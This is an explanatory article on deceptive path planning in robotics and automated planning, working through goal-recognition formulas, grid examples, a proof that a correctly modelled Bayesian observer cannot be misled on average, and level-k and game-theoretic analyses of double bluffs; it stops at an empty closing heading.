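# Why deception tuned to naive goal recognizers fails against strategic observers

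## How does a simple goal recognizer work, and how do planners deceive it?

Deceptive path planning is the problem of choosing a route so that someone watching cannot tell where it leads until late in the journey. The subject spans robotics and automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five destinations while an observer waits to send an assassin as soon as the destination is clear. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of trucks full of cash. In *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles and a person has to guess which.

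A *mover* travels to one of several candidate goals and may try to hide which one. An *observer*, either a person or a program, knows the map and the candidates, sees the path so far, and tries to infer the goal. A *goal recognizer* is any procedure that turns part of a path into a probability for each candidate. The observer eventually sees the path end at the true goal, so the mover can only influence how long the observer stays wrong or unsure.

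### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning reverses a planner's task by starting with actions and inferring which goal they would serve well. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that people understand each other this way. According to their theory, people expect others to pursue goals fairly efficiently and use Bayes' rule to infer those goals from behaviour. In three experiments, participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where they were going or what they would do next. Models of this kind predicted the judgements well, which supports the idea that people assume efficiency, at least when watching animated figures in simple mazes.

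Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned the idea into a procedure that runs on ordinary planning software. For each goal, they compare the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions with the cost of the lowest-cost plan that does not. The lower the first cost is relative to the second, the better the goal explains what the observer saw. An earlier version of their method kept only goals for which the behaviour was perfectly efficient, so a single wasted step could rule out the true goal. The 2010 version ranks goals instead of discarding them. In their example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with six candidate goals, along a route that is not the shortest way to any of them. The older method would have rejected all six. The newer one favours three goals up to the third step, a different pair after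 the seventh, and only the true goal after the eleventh.

The program also did well in larger tests. When it was given half the actions of a plan and used costs from an optimal planner, it ranked the true goal first or tied for first in all six test domains. However, the actions were sampled from optimal or suboptimal plans for a hidden goal, and none of those plans was designed to mislead.

For movement on a map, the recognizer comes down to one line:

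P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[c + d(n, G) − d(s, G)])

G is a candidate goal. P(G) is its *prior*, the probability the observer gives it before the mover sets off, and P(G | path) is its *posterior*, the probability after seeing part of the path. The cost of the path so far is c, the start is s, and the mover's current position is n. The lowest cost of getting from one place to another is d, so d(n, G) is the lowest cost of reaching G from the current position, and d(s, G) is the lowest cost of the whole trip from the start. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and then divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to one.

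The expression in square brackets is the *cost difference*, the extra cost of reaching G by way of the path seen so far. If the mover has taken no detour on the way to G, the cost difference is zero. Each unit added to the cost difference divides G's score by e.

### The grid

Suppose, for example, that a mover starts at (4,0) on a grid and can step left, right, up or down at a cost of 1 per step. Goal A is at (0,4) and goal B is at (8,4), so the start and the two goals are all 8 steps from one another. Both goals have the same prior probability, and the true goal is B.

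The mover takes two steps left, to (2,0), at a cost of 2. From there A is 6 steps away and B is 10.

- For A, the cost difference is 2 + 6 − 8 = 0.
- For B, it is 2 + 10 − 8 = 4.

A's score is exp(0) = 1 and B's is exp(−4), about 0.018. Dividing each score by their sum shows that, after two steps in the wrong direction, the recognizer gives A a probability of about 98.2% and B, the true goal, only about 1.8%.

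That figure depends on how efficient the observer expects the mover to be and on the observer's priors. Ramírez and Geffner represent expected efficiency with a positive constant, β, which multiplies the cost difference. The line above uses β = 1. With β = 0.5, B's probability would be about 12%, and as β approaches zero, the path's effect disappears. If the observer had begun 90% sure of B, the same two steps with β = 1 would have left B at about 14%.

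The cost so far, c, doesn't affect the result, because every goal's score contains the same factor exp(−c), which cancels when each score is divided by the total. That leaves P(G) × exp(d(s, G) − d(n, G)), which depends on the mover's path only through its start and current position. If the mover had first gone two steps right and then four steps left, it would also be at (2,0), but at a cost of 6 instead of 2. The cost differences would be 4 and 8 instead of 0 and 4, and B's probability would still be 1.8%.

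Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved a version of this result and called it counter-intuitive. Their proof covers the ranking of goals but not the exact probabilities, because their recognizer converts cost differences into probabilities with a slightly different curve. On the grid, again with β = 1, that curve gives B a probability of 3.5% if the sum includes the two steps already taken and 11.9% if it doesn't, so A is ahead either way. With the plain exponential, the percentages are the same whether or not those steps are included.

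An observer or a mover can therefore calculate the probabilities for every square before anyone moves. Masters and Sardina call the result a heat map. On this grid, the probabilities between the two goals depend only on the column. B's probability is 50% in column 4, 12% in column 3, 88% in column 5, and 0.03% in column 0.

Another consequence is that the recognizer ignores the route the mover took to its current position. Masters and Sardina concede that a traveller who zigzags between many airport gates gets the same probabilities as one who walked directly to the same spot. Similarly, if the mover on the grid walks through A and comes out one square to the right, the recognizer gives A a probability of 99.8%, although a person would probably conclude that A was not the destination.

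### Turning the recognizer into an objective

If the mover can compute what the observer will believe at each square, it can search for the path that makes those beliefs as wrong as possible. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* that researchers commonly treat deceptive planning as the inverse of goal recognition.

Dragan and colleagues first asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot-shaped robot, in scenes with two or three possible goals. The main scenes had two goals. In 67% of cases from these scenes, the volunteers exaggerated a movement towards the wrong goal before turning to the right one. In another 7%, they went to the wrong goal without exaggerating. They alternated between the goals in about 14% of cases, and kept the robot's intention unclear for as long as possible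 in about 5%.

The researchers then wrote the three main strategies as optimization problems, using the recognizer above for the probabilities:

- A *decoy path* makes the probability of a chosen false goal, added up over the whole journey, as large as possible. With only two goals this is the same as making the probability of the true goal as small as possible.
- A *switching path* follows a timetable. In the default version the path favours the false goal for the first quarter of the journey, the true goal for the second, and then each once more.
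- An *ambiguous path* makes the gap between the probabilities of the two leading goals, again added up over the journey, as small as possible.

A program starts from the predictable path and gradually bends it in whichever direction improves the objective. In the model, the decoy path keeps the true goal's probability lowest throughout, so the observer becomes confident in the wrong goal rather than unsure. People who saw a path only once were also fooled most often by the decoy.

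Papers on this topic often use terms from military deception. A decoy path is a form of *simulation* (showing the false), and an ambiguous path is a form of *dissimulation* (hiding the real). On the grid, the simplest decoy path goes left and up to A, then along the top row to B. The simplest ambiguous path goes straight up column 4, where A and B are equally likely at every square, and turns right at (4,4). A switching path could weave between columns 3 and 5, which would move the probability of B back and forth between 12% and 88%.

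The same objectives are still in use. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) describes a recognizer that again needs only the start and the current position, but uses a smoothed version of the minimum path cost to allow for some inefficiency. In its decoy objective, the penalty for each step is 1 plus the probability of the true goal minus the probability of the most likely false goal. At (2,0) on the grid, the penalty is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 2, close to the best possible for a deceiver. The planner minimizes the total penalty while requiring the mover to reach the true goal, since otherwise the mover could just go to the decoy and stay there.

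### Measuring how much of a path deceives

Masters and Sardina (2017) proposed measures for comparing such paths. They call a step *truthful* if the true goal is strictly more probable than every other goal at that point, and *deceptive* otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The *last deceptive point* is the final deceptive step on the path, after which the true goal remains the most probable.

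They measure deception in three ways. *Extent* is how far the mover has got by the last deceptive point. They measure this by path completion, which is the lowest path cost from the start to the true goal minus the lowest cost still remaining. They don't count steps, because a mover could circle a false goal without making progress. *Density* is one divided by the number of truthful steps. *Magnitude* is the strength of the deception at a single step, measured either as the likeliest false goal's lead in probability over the true one or, for ambiguity, as entropy, the standard measure of how evenly probabilities are spread. At (2,0) the false goal leads by 96 percentage points and the entropy is 0.13 bits. At (4,4) the lead is zero and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two goals.

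The map limits the extent of the deception. On the top row between A and B, at a distance r from B, the cost difference (leaving out the cost so far) is r − 8 for B and (8 − r) − 8 for A. These are equal when r = 4, so the two goals tie at (4,4). Masters and Sardina call this distance the *radius of maximum probability*. Inside it, the true goal is always the most probable, whatever route the mover took. Their general formula adds the distance between the true and false goals to the distance from the start to the true goal, subtracts the distance from the start to the false goal, and halves the result. With several false goals, the radius is the smallest of these values. A false goal at (6,4) would reduce the radius to 2, so a mover can hide for longer when there is a plausible alternative near its real destination.

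Here is how three paths to B compare on the original grid:

| Path to B | Cost | Probability of B on the way | Last deceptive point | Truthful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four, up four | 8 | 88% after one step, over 99.9% after four | (4,0), the start | 8 |
| Up four, right four (ambiguous) | 8 | 50% as far as (4,4) | (4,4) | 4 |
| Left four, up four, right eight (decoy) | 16 | Down to 0.03%, back to 50% at (4,4) | (4,4) | 4 |

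The decoy path and the ambiguous path have the same extent and density but differ in magnitude, and the decoy path is twice as long. The ambiguous path adds no distance because the layout is symmetrical. Most maps don't allow this.

Masters and Sardina tried four strategies on 50 problems built on video-game maps, each with three extra candidate goals placed at random. The best honest paths had an average path cost of 215.9. Passing through a false goal first raised this to 375.2, about 74% more. Two other strategies headed for the farthest point at which deception was still possible and then turned to the goal. They averaged about 245, but their paths included some truthful steps. The fourth strategy searched for a path to the same point that avoided every truthful square. It was deceptive at every check up to that point and averaged 248.7, about 15% more than the honest path. Their program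 took thousands of times longer to find such paths than honest ones, mainly because it calculated the probabilities during the search. Calculating them beforehand and storing them in a heat map would remove most of that delay.

The perfect score confirms only that the search worked as designed. The strategy removes squares that one model of the observer marks as truthful, and the test used the same model to check the resulting path. The test therefore doesn't show whether the path would deceive any other observer.

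### An observer who never changes

Masters and Sardina state two simplifying assumptions. The observer is *naive*, meaning she does not expect deception, and she takes the mover to be rational. They thought this reasonable for a first or only encounter, and expected that an observer who met the same mover repeatedly might adapt. The whole family of recognizers makes the second assumption. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) also describes the cost-based approach as taking behaviour close to an efficient plan for a goal as evidence that the agent wants that goal.

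Some later work relaxes parts of this setup. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, designed a recognizer that becomes less confident when the mover behaves inefficiently, whether from confusion or guile. This guards against being confidently wrong, but it doesn't work out where a deceiver would be going. The observer that Suttle and colleagues study can close roads or make them harder to travel, but it chooses which to close using beliefs from the same kind of formula. Liu and colleagues say that their methods need no explicit model of the observer, but one of them picks, at each step, the action that leaves a set of goal probabilities as even as possible, and those probabilities again fall exponentially with departures from efficient behaviour.

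Liu and colleagues also note that optimizing against a model of the observer gives the best result only if the model matches the real observer, which they consider unlikely. Five years later, Cao and colleagues still found that most methods for deceptive path planning handle a single encounter with an observer who does not learn. They also found that the reinforcement-learning methods they discuss assume the mover knows the observer's model.

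In the standard setup, the observer is a fixed function from positions to probabilities, and the mover knows this function before setting out. The function cannot represent a *strategic observer*, whose inference takes account of how a mover who wants to deceive would behave, because its formula includes distances and priors but not the mover's reasons to hide. At (2,0), it gives B a probability of 1.8% whether or not the mover has a reason to mislead.

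## Why does a decoy path reveal the goal to an observer who expects deception?

A strategic observer doesn't ask how efficient the path would be for each goal. She asks how often a mover bound for each goal would take it:

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × P(path | G)

P(path | G) is the probability that a mover bound for G, following its usual strategy, starts out along this path. The naive recognizer uses exp(−cost difference) instead, in effect assuming that movers rarely take detours. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, give their observer the strategic rule and apply it one step at a time.

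Suppose every mover on the grid heads for the wrong goal first, and the observer knows this. A mover bound for B always starts with two steps left, so P(path | B) = 1. A mover bound for A always starts to the right, so P(path | A) = 0. With even priors, the posterior for B at (2,0) is (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 100%. The naive observer assigned B a probability of 1.8% after the same two steps.

The strategic observer is already certain of B after one step left, whereas one honest step to the right would have made the naive observer only 88% certain. By Masters and Sardina's measures, all 16 steps of the decoy path are now truthful instead of 4, and the last deceptive point moves from (4,4) back to the start. The mover therefore gains nothing by walking twice the necessary distance.

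When there are only two possible goals, a mover that always signals the false one gives away as much information as a mover that always signals the true one. Dragan and colleagues make much the same point about their robot, noting that if it always conveys the decoy, the actual goal must be the other one. An observer who expects this could even keep the naive recognizer and swap its answers, reading 98.2% for A as 98.2% for B, so the more the mover appears to be heading for A, the surer the observer becomes of B.

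### More than two goals

Adding a third goal, C, at (4,8) keeps the layout symmetrical, because C is 8 steps from the start and from each of the other goals. Each goal now has a prior of one third, and each mover picks one of its two false goals at random and heads there first.

Two steps to the left now rule out A, because a mover bound for A would have feinted towards B or C. Movers bound for B and for C choose A as their decoy equally often, so B and C each have a probability of 50%. The decoy has therefore raised the probability of the true goal from 33% to 50%. With k equally likely goals, it rises from 1/k to 1/(k − 1), an increase that shrinks quickly as k grows.

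This depends on the mover choosing the decoy at random. If movers bound for B always feint towards A, those bound for C towards B, and those bound for A towards C, the first step reveals the goal again. A second feint can also reveal it. Some volunteers who drew paths for Dragan and colleagues made the robot convey one false goal, then another, before it turned to the real one. With three goals, an observer who knew that habit could identify the real goal as soon as the second feint began.

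An observer can discover a fixed rule without having watched the mover before. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) considers an adversary who can run the robot's own planning program. She enters each candidate as the true goal and checks which run reproduces the behaviour she saw. As a defence, the robot draws a random set of k goals that includes the true one, picks one of the k at random, and plans as if that were its goal. The adversary gets only limited sensor readings, and the robot's plan must keep them consistent with all k goals. If the goals are independent, even an adversary who has unlimited computing power and knows about the randomization then identifies the true goal with probability at most 1/k.

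The random pick can land on the true goal, which matters because never heading for the true goal would give the observer a clue. If the movers on the three-goal grid chose their first direction from all three goals instead of only the two false ones, two steps left would be equally likely for every mover, and the probability of B would stay at 33% instead of rising to 50%.

### How much suspicion is enough?

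Few observers would think that every mover deceives. Go back to two goals and suppose that a share e of movers deceive, whichever goal they have, while the rest are honest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that honest movers take their sideways steps first. Two steps left then come either from an honest mover bound for A, with probability 1 − e, or from a deceiver bound for B, with probability e. With even priors,

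P(B | two steps left) = ½e / (½e + ½(1 − e)) = e

The observer's posterior probability for B equals the share of movers she believes are deceivers. If she thinks that one mover in ten deceives, she gives B 10%. The decoy therefore misleads her only while that share is below one half. At one half, she learns nothing from the two steps. Above one half, the decoy leads her to consider B the more likely goal, and the mover would have hidden its goal better by walking honestly.

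At (2,0) the naive observer gives B the same probability as an observer who thinks about one mover in 56 deceives. But each step left misleads the naive observer more, lowering its probability for B from 12% after one step to 0.03% after four. The suspicious observer's probability for B stays at e throughout, because an honest mover bound for A would have taken the same steps.

The threshold depends on the priors. If the observer starts out 90% sure of B and thinks that 20% of movers deceive, two steps left lower her confidence in B only to 69%. A would become the favourite only if she thought that fewer than 10% of movers deceive.

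The threshold also depends on how honest movers behave. Only 15 of the 70 shortest routes from the start to A begin with two steps left. If honest movers choose among these routes at random while deceivers still go straight to the left, taking two steps left becomes stronger evidence of deception. At e = 0.1 the posterior for B is 34% instead of 10%, and the decoy stops misleading once suspicion reaches about 18%. One participant in a study by Dragan and colleagues seems to have reasoned similarly. Asked to reach for one object while deceiving a watcher, the participant moved towards the other object in the ordinary way, explaining that in a game an exaggerated movement would make the opponent suspicious.

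### The average cannot fall below the prior

A deceiver still does well when the observer's suspicion is low, but its success depends on the other movers being honest, and they reveal their goals. With e = 0.1, one in ten of the movers bound for B goes left, and the observer then assigns B a probability of 10%. The other nine go right, and she assigns B a probability of 90%. Averaged over all movers bound for B, the probability she assigns to B is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 90% = 82%.

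| Share of deceivers (e) | Posterior for B after two steps left | Posterior for B after two steps right | Average over all movers bound for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 98% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column never goes below the prior of 50%. The same holds on any map, with any number of goals and any strategy, as long as the observer has the right prior and the right model of the strategy.

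To prove it, let z be the path seen so far and p the prior probability that the goal is B. Let f(z) be the probability that a mover bound for B takes z, and m(z) the probability that a mover takes z when its goal is unknown.

1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for B after z is p × f(z)/m(z).
2. Movers bound for B take each path z with probability f(z). Their average posterior is therefore p times the average of f(z)/m(z), weighted by f(z). It remains to show that this average ratio is at least 1.
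3. Turn the ratio upside down. The average of m(z)/f(z), with the same weights, is the sum of f(z) × m(z)/f(z), which is the sum of m(z) over the paths that a mover bound for B might take. Since m(z) is a probability, the sum is at most 1.
4. Jensen's inequality says that when a function curves upwards, as 1/x does for positive x, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. So the average of f(z)/m(z) is at least 1 divided by the average of m(z)/f(z), and that is at least 1.

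For example, when e = 0.1, the ratio f/m is 0.2 for two steps left and 1.8 for two steps right. The weighted average is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.64, and half of that is 0.82, the 82% in the table.

Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove a slightly stronger version in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*. They show that the average logarithm of the posterior is at least the logarithm of the prior, which implies the result for the plain average. I. J. Good had published essentially the same theorem in 1965 and credited it to Turing.

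The average posterior for the true goal exceeds its prior by the variance of the posterior across all movers, divided by the prior. At e = 0.1, the posterior is 10% or 90% equally often, so the variance is 0.16 and the average posterior is again 0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.82. Any strategy that changes this observer's belief therefore moves it towards the truth on average.

An observer who acts only once she is, say, 80% sure may care less about her average posterior than about how often it reaches that level. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows that, for any threshold she chooses, her posterior for B reaches it at least as often when B is the true goal as it does across all movers.

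### What a score below the prior measures

The average equals the prior only when movers bound for B take each path exactly as often as movers bound for other goals. For example, if everyone on the grid walks up column 4, the observer stays at 50% until the mover turns. A mover can therefore conceal its goal, at least for a while, from an observer with the right model, but it cannot mislead her on average.

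When an experiment finds that the observer's average probability for the true goal is below the prior, the gap measures an error in the observer's model. If all movers bound for B take the decoy path, the naive observer assigns B an average probability of 1.8% after two steps, about 48 percentage points below the prior. An observer with the right model would assign B a probability of 100%. The mover keeps this 48-point advantage only as long as the naive observer's assumptions about movers' behavior stay wrong.

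The average has to include every mover bound for B, whether honest or deceptive. Suppose an observer rightly expects 10% of movers to deceive, and a researcher tests her only on the deceivers. She will score 10%, far below the prior, because her model is right for the wider population but wrong for the test, where every mover deceives.

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, tested deception against observers that learn. In their game, four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to find and shoot him, and one green player cuts wood. Blue players don't know who is on which team. The researchers rewarded some red players for actions that should lower the others' belief in their true role. At the end of training, blue players who faced these opponents gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with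 0.707 for those facing ordinary red players. The researchers calculate that a blue player going by team sizes alone would have scored 0.659, and conclude that the deceived players did worse than if they had seen nothing of the game.

If so, the blue players had a wrong model of how red behaves. (The logarithmic version of the theorem covers these figures, which are geometric averages.) The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval around 0.617 is ±0.08, which includes 0.659. The baseline is also hard to reproduce. A blue player who knows its own role and guesses the other five from the team sizes would assign a probability of 0.6 to each blue teammate's true role and 0.2 to that of each red or green player. The geometric average over all six players is then about 0.45, and by that standard even the deceived players learned something from watching.

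The reward is the negative logarithm of the factor by which a Bayesian observer would multiply her belief in red's true role. By the theorem, red can average a reward above zero only if the observer's model of red is wrong.

### When the guarantee doesn't hold

The guarantee holds on average, so a single path can still mislead, and this can even happen most of the time. In an example from Francetich and Kreps, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. A loaded die shows a five one time in five, and a fair die one time in six. If the die is loaded, there is an 80% chance that the first throw isn't a five, and Alice's belief that it is loaded then drops to 9.6%. Her average belief still rises to 10.06%, because a five raises it by enough to outweigh the more frequent drops.

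Large errors must be rare, though, for an observer with the right model and even priors. Suppose a path leads her to give B a probability of 1.8%. Movers bound for A must then take that path about 55 times as often as movers bound for B. Even if every mover bound for A takes it, at most about 1.8% of movers bound for B can take it and mislead her that badly, whereas the decoy path misled the naive observer that badly every time.

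The guarantee also applies only to single goals, but an observer may care about a group of goals. Take three equally likely goals again, and suppose movers bound for A and B start left while those bound for C start right. The observer wants to know whether to guard the eastern side, where B and C are. When the true goal is B, two steps left raise her belief in B from 33% to 50%, as the theorem requires, but lower her belief that the goal is either B or C from 67% to 50%. So a mover bound for B can reliably mislead her about the side of the map while raising her belief in its true goal.

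The proof holds for any prior, so even if the observer starts with a wrong one, her average belief in the true goal can't fall below it. That average can fall below the true frequency, however. Suppose that half of all movers are bound for B, but the observer starts at 10%, and that e is 0.1. Seeing two steps left lowers her belief in B to 1.2%, and seeing two steps right raises it to 50%. Her average belief in B for movers bound there is 45%, well above 10% but short of the true 50%. Averaged over all movers, her belief in B rises only to about 26%. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove more generally that with two possible states, information moves the average belief of someone with a wrong prior towards the right prior but not past it, though it may stop well short.

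A wrong model of the strategy is more serious, because the proof assumes that f(z) describes what movers bound for B really do. But the observer can tolerate some error. If she thinks that a share s of movers deceive and the real share is e, the probability she gives the true goal averages ½ + 2(e − ½)(s − ½). This is below one half only if s and e are on opposite sides of one half, so she needs to know whether most movers deceive, but not the exact share. For example, if she expects 5% of movers to deceive and 30% really do, she still gives the true goal 68% on average.

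An observer who is certain that every mover feints can also be misled. When a mover bound for B walks straight towards B, this observer assigns B a probability of 0%.

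## Does a double bluff help, and where does the reasoning stop?

A mover attempts a *double bluff* when it heads openly for its true goal because it expects the observer to suspect a trick. On the grid, this adds no steps, since the path is the shortest one. But the observer may anticipate the double bluff, and the mover may anticipate that she will.

### A chain that goes round in circles

*Level-k reasoning* divides this regress into numbered steps. Mover 0 is honest. Observer k plays the best response to mover k, and mover k + 1 plays the best response to observer k. When there are two possible goals, a trusting observer picks the one the mover seems to be heading for, and a distrustful observer picks the other.

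| Level | Mover | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes straight to its goal | Trusts |
| 1 | Takes a decoy path | Distrusts |
| 2 | Goes straight (double bluff) | Trusts |
| 3 | Takes a decoy path | Distrusts |

From there the pattern repeats every two levels. Observer 2 reasons two levels deeper than observer 0 but acts the same way, so the same decoy fools both. Movers 0 and 2 also take the same route, so the path doesn't reveal the mover's level.

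Reasoning more levels deep than the opponent is therefore no advantage in itself. Mover 1 fools observer 0, but mover 2, who reasons one level further, walks straight to its goal, and observer 0 identifies the goal because she believes what she sees. The mover wins whenever the two levels differ by an odd number, even if its own level is lower. Mover 0, for example, fools observer 1 by being honest.

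### The 50/50 equilibrium

Suppose the mover scores +1 if the observer picks the wrong goal and −1 if she picks the right one, and the observer scores the opposite. The mover's payoffs are then:

| | Observer trusts | Observer distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Mover heads for the true goal (truth) | −1 | +1 |
| Mover heads for the false goal (lie) | +1 | −1 |

Game theorists call this game matching pennies. No pair of choices is stable, because the loser would always gain by switching. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where both sides choose at random.

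To find it, let q be the probability that the mover lies.

- If the observer trusts, she scores (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average.
- If she distrusts, she scores 2q − 1.

The observer should always trust when q, the probability that the mover lies, is below one half, and always distrust when it is above one half. If the mover lies 60% of the time, she can distrust every time and average +0.2. She has nothing to exploit only at q = ½. By the same calculation, she must trust exactly half the time to leave the mover nothing to exploit. Both sides then average zero, and the observer is right as often as if she had tossed a coin without watching. This is the case from the previous section in which half of all movers deceive and two steps left give her no information.

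The even split depends on the payoffs. The decoy path on the grid is twice as long as the direct one, so suppose that lying lowers the mover's payoff by 0.4 points. A lie then earns 2t − 1 − 0.4, where t is the probability that the observer trusts, and the truth earns 1 − 2t. These are equal at t = 0.6. The mover still lies half the time, because that keeps the observer indifferent, but the observer now trusts 60% of the time instead of half.

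Unequal stakes also change how often the mover chooses each target. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* models the D-Day landings of 1944 as a lopsided game of matching pennies, with deliberately exaggerated payoffs. The Allies gain 2 by attacking Calais undefended and 1 by attacking Normandy undefended, and lose 1 if they attack the defended site. Each Allied gain is an equal German loss, and vice versa. In equilibrium, the Germans defend Calais 60% of the time and the Allies attack it only 40% of the time, although it is the more valuable target.

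These games treat a whole path as one choice. Rostobaya and colleagues compute an equilibrium for movement itself, in which the attacker chooses randomly between shortest and longer paths.

### Guessing how deep the observers are

A mover that knows its observers can do better than an even mix. Here are two invented populations, with the share of observers at each level and the share that each strategy would fool:

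| Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Decoy fools | Double bluff fools | 50/50 mix fools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 20% | 5% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 45% | 55% | 50% |

The decoy works on observers at levels 0 and 2, and the double bluff works on those at levels 1 and 3. The decoy does better against the first population and the double bluff against the second. A mover that can't tell which population it faces should choose the decoy if it gives the first a probability above one third, and the double bluff otherwise. If it guesses wrong, it does worse than if it had chosen by coin toss. A coin toss needs no guess, but it gives up the ten percentage points the decoy would gain against the first population or the five the double bluff would gain against the second.

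Some observers may reason about the population. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied feint at Calais and models how players misrepresent their intentions when some opponents reason only to a limited depth. In some of the cases it analyses, rational players exploit the limited reasoners and are never fooled themselves.

Suppose 60% of observers always trust, 20% always distrust, and 20% work out what a mover who knows these shares would do. The mover sends a decoy every time. The last group anticipates this and distrusts, but the decoy still fools 60% of observers. A double bluff would fool only the 40% who distrust, so the mover has no reason to change.

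If the shares are instead 40%, 20% and 40%, a constant decoy would fool only 40% of observers, because all the reasoning observers would distrust it. The mover would switch to the double bluff, and the reasoning observers would then switch too. In equilibrium, the mover again mixes the two evenly, while the reasoning observers trust a quarter of the time, which brings overall trust to 50%. The observers who always trust are now fooled half the time instead of every time, not because they have learned anything but because enough other observers would distrust a constant decoy to make the mover abandon it.

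### How deep do people reason?

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) used experimental games to estimate how deeply people reason. In one game, the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick about 33. Unlimited reasoning leads to zero. Groups typically average between 20 and 35, and move close to zero if they play repeatedly.

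In their model, step-0 players choose at random. Each deeper player believes that everyone else thinks fewer steps, estimates the relative shares of those shallower players correctly, and responds to that mixture. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is its mean. Across 24 beauty-contest data sets, the median estimate of the mean was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 explain results from nearly 100 games, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 for games that nobody has measured.

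That figure is less useful to a mover in the hiding game than in the beauty contest. A rough estimate of depth gives a rough forecast in the beauty contest, because each further step moves the answer towards zero. In the hiding game each step reverses the answer, so the mover needs to know whether the level is odd or even.

The cycle exists only because people expect an honest mover at the start. If mover 0 instead tossed a coin between the goals, as a step-0 player would, observer 0 would have nothing to respond to, mover 1 would have nothing to exploit, and every level would stay at 50/50.

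Suppose they do, with levels on both sides following a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. About 22% are then at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3, and 7% deeper. If each level responds only to a single opposing level, as in the chain above, 52.5% of observers trust the path they see, so a decoy fools barely more than half of them. If players instead respond to the mixture of opponents up to that level, about 60% trust it, mainly because level-3 observers now face slightly more straight-walking movers than decoys and switch to trusting.

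Some evidence supports the mixture. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) had some participants play games and others predict what they would do. The predictors often expected a few players to be naive and others to best respond to those naive players.

### Telling the truth to deceive

People do try double bluffs, at least when they deceive with words. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, ran an experiment with 570 participants in pairs. The sender in each pair knew what two options would pay each of them. One option was better for the sender and the other for the receiver, so the sender could gain by misleading. The sender told the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose. Between 25% and 32% of senders, depending on the stakes, told the truth and expected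 the receiver to choose the other option.

Most of these senders had misjudged the receivers. They thought only about a third would follow the message, but receivers followed it 72% of the time. In the version with the highest stakes, the sender got €15 from one option and €5 from the other, and 74% of receivers followed the message. If receivers were equally likely to follow true and false messages, senders earned an average of €12.40 by lying and €7.60 by telling the truth.

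The receivers had little reason to be suspicious, because they never saw the payoffs and didn't learn what the other option would have paid. An observer guarding a target knows that the attacker wants to mislead her, so the receivers' 72% rate of trust is weak evidence of how often she would trust a signal.

It is also hard to tell a double bluff from honesty by a sender who expects to be disbelieved. In *Who's the deceiver?*, Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024) added a second game in which the sender's message decided the outcome directly, so a sender who wanted the selfish outcome could choose it. By this test, about 40% of the apparent double-bluffers were truth-tellers who expected disbelief. Conversely, about 25% of the senders who had looked honest were suspected double-bluffers who may have hidden their intentions when asked. Sutter checked intentions by having teams play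 and filming their discussions, and the great majority of teams that sent the true message intended to deceive.

### Does deeper reasoning pay?

*Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what others believe and want. A first-order player reasons about what the opponent thinks, and a second-order player also considers what the opponent thinks about the player's own thoughts. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) reviews simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which second-order players earned more than first-order ones, who earned more than players with no theory of mind. The result held in competitive games and in repeated games where the players' interests partly overlapped. People don't start out reasoning at higher orders, but in a repeated negotiation game they used higher-order reasoning much more often against a second-order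 program than against simpler ones.

*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) cites the same group for diminishing returns beyond second-order reasoning, and Aitchison and colleagues relied on a finding of this kind when they limited their deceptive agents to the second order. Even second-order reasoning may not help when every agent is modeling the others. In *HARBOR* (2025), agents bid against one another in auctions. When all of them inferred each other's beliefs, they bid more aggressively, and the agent with second-order reasoning didn't always make more profit.

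### The buyer who wants the other fruit

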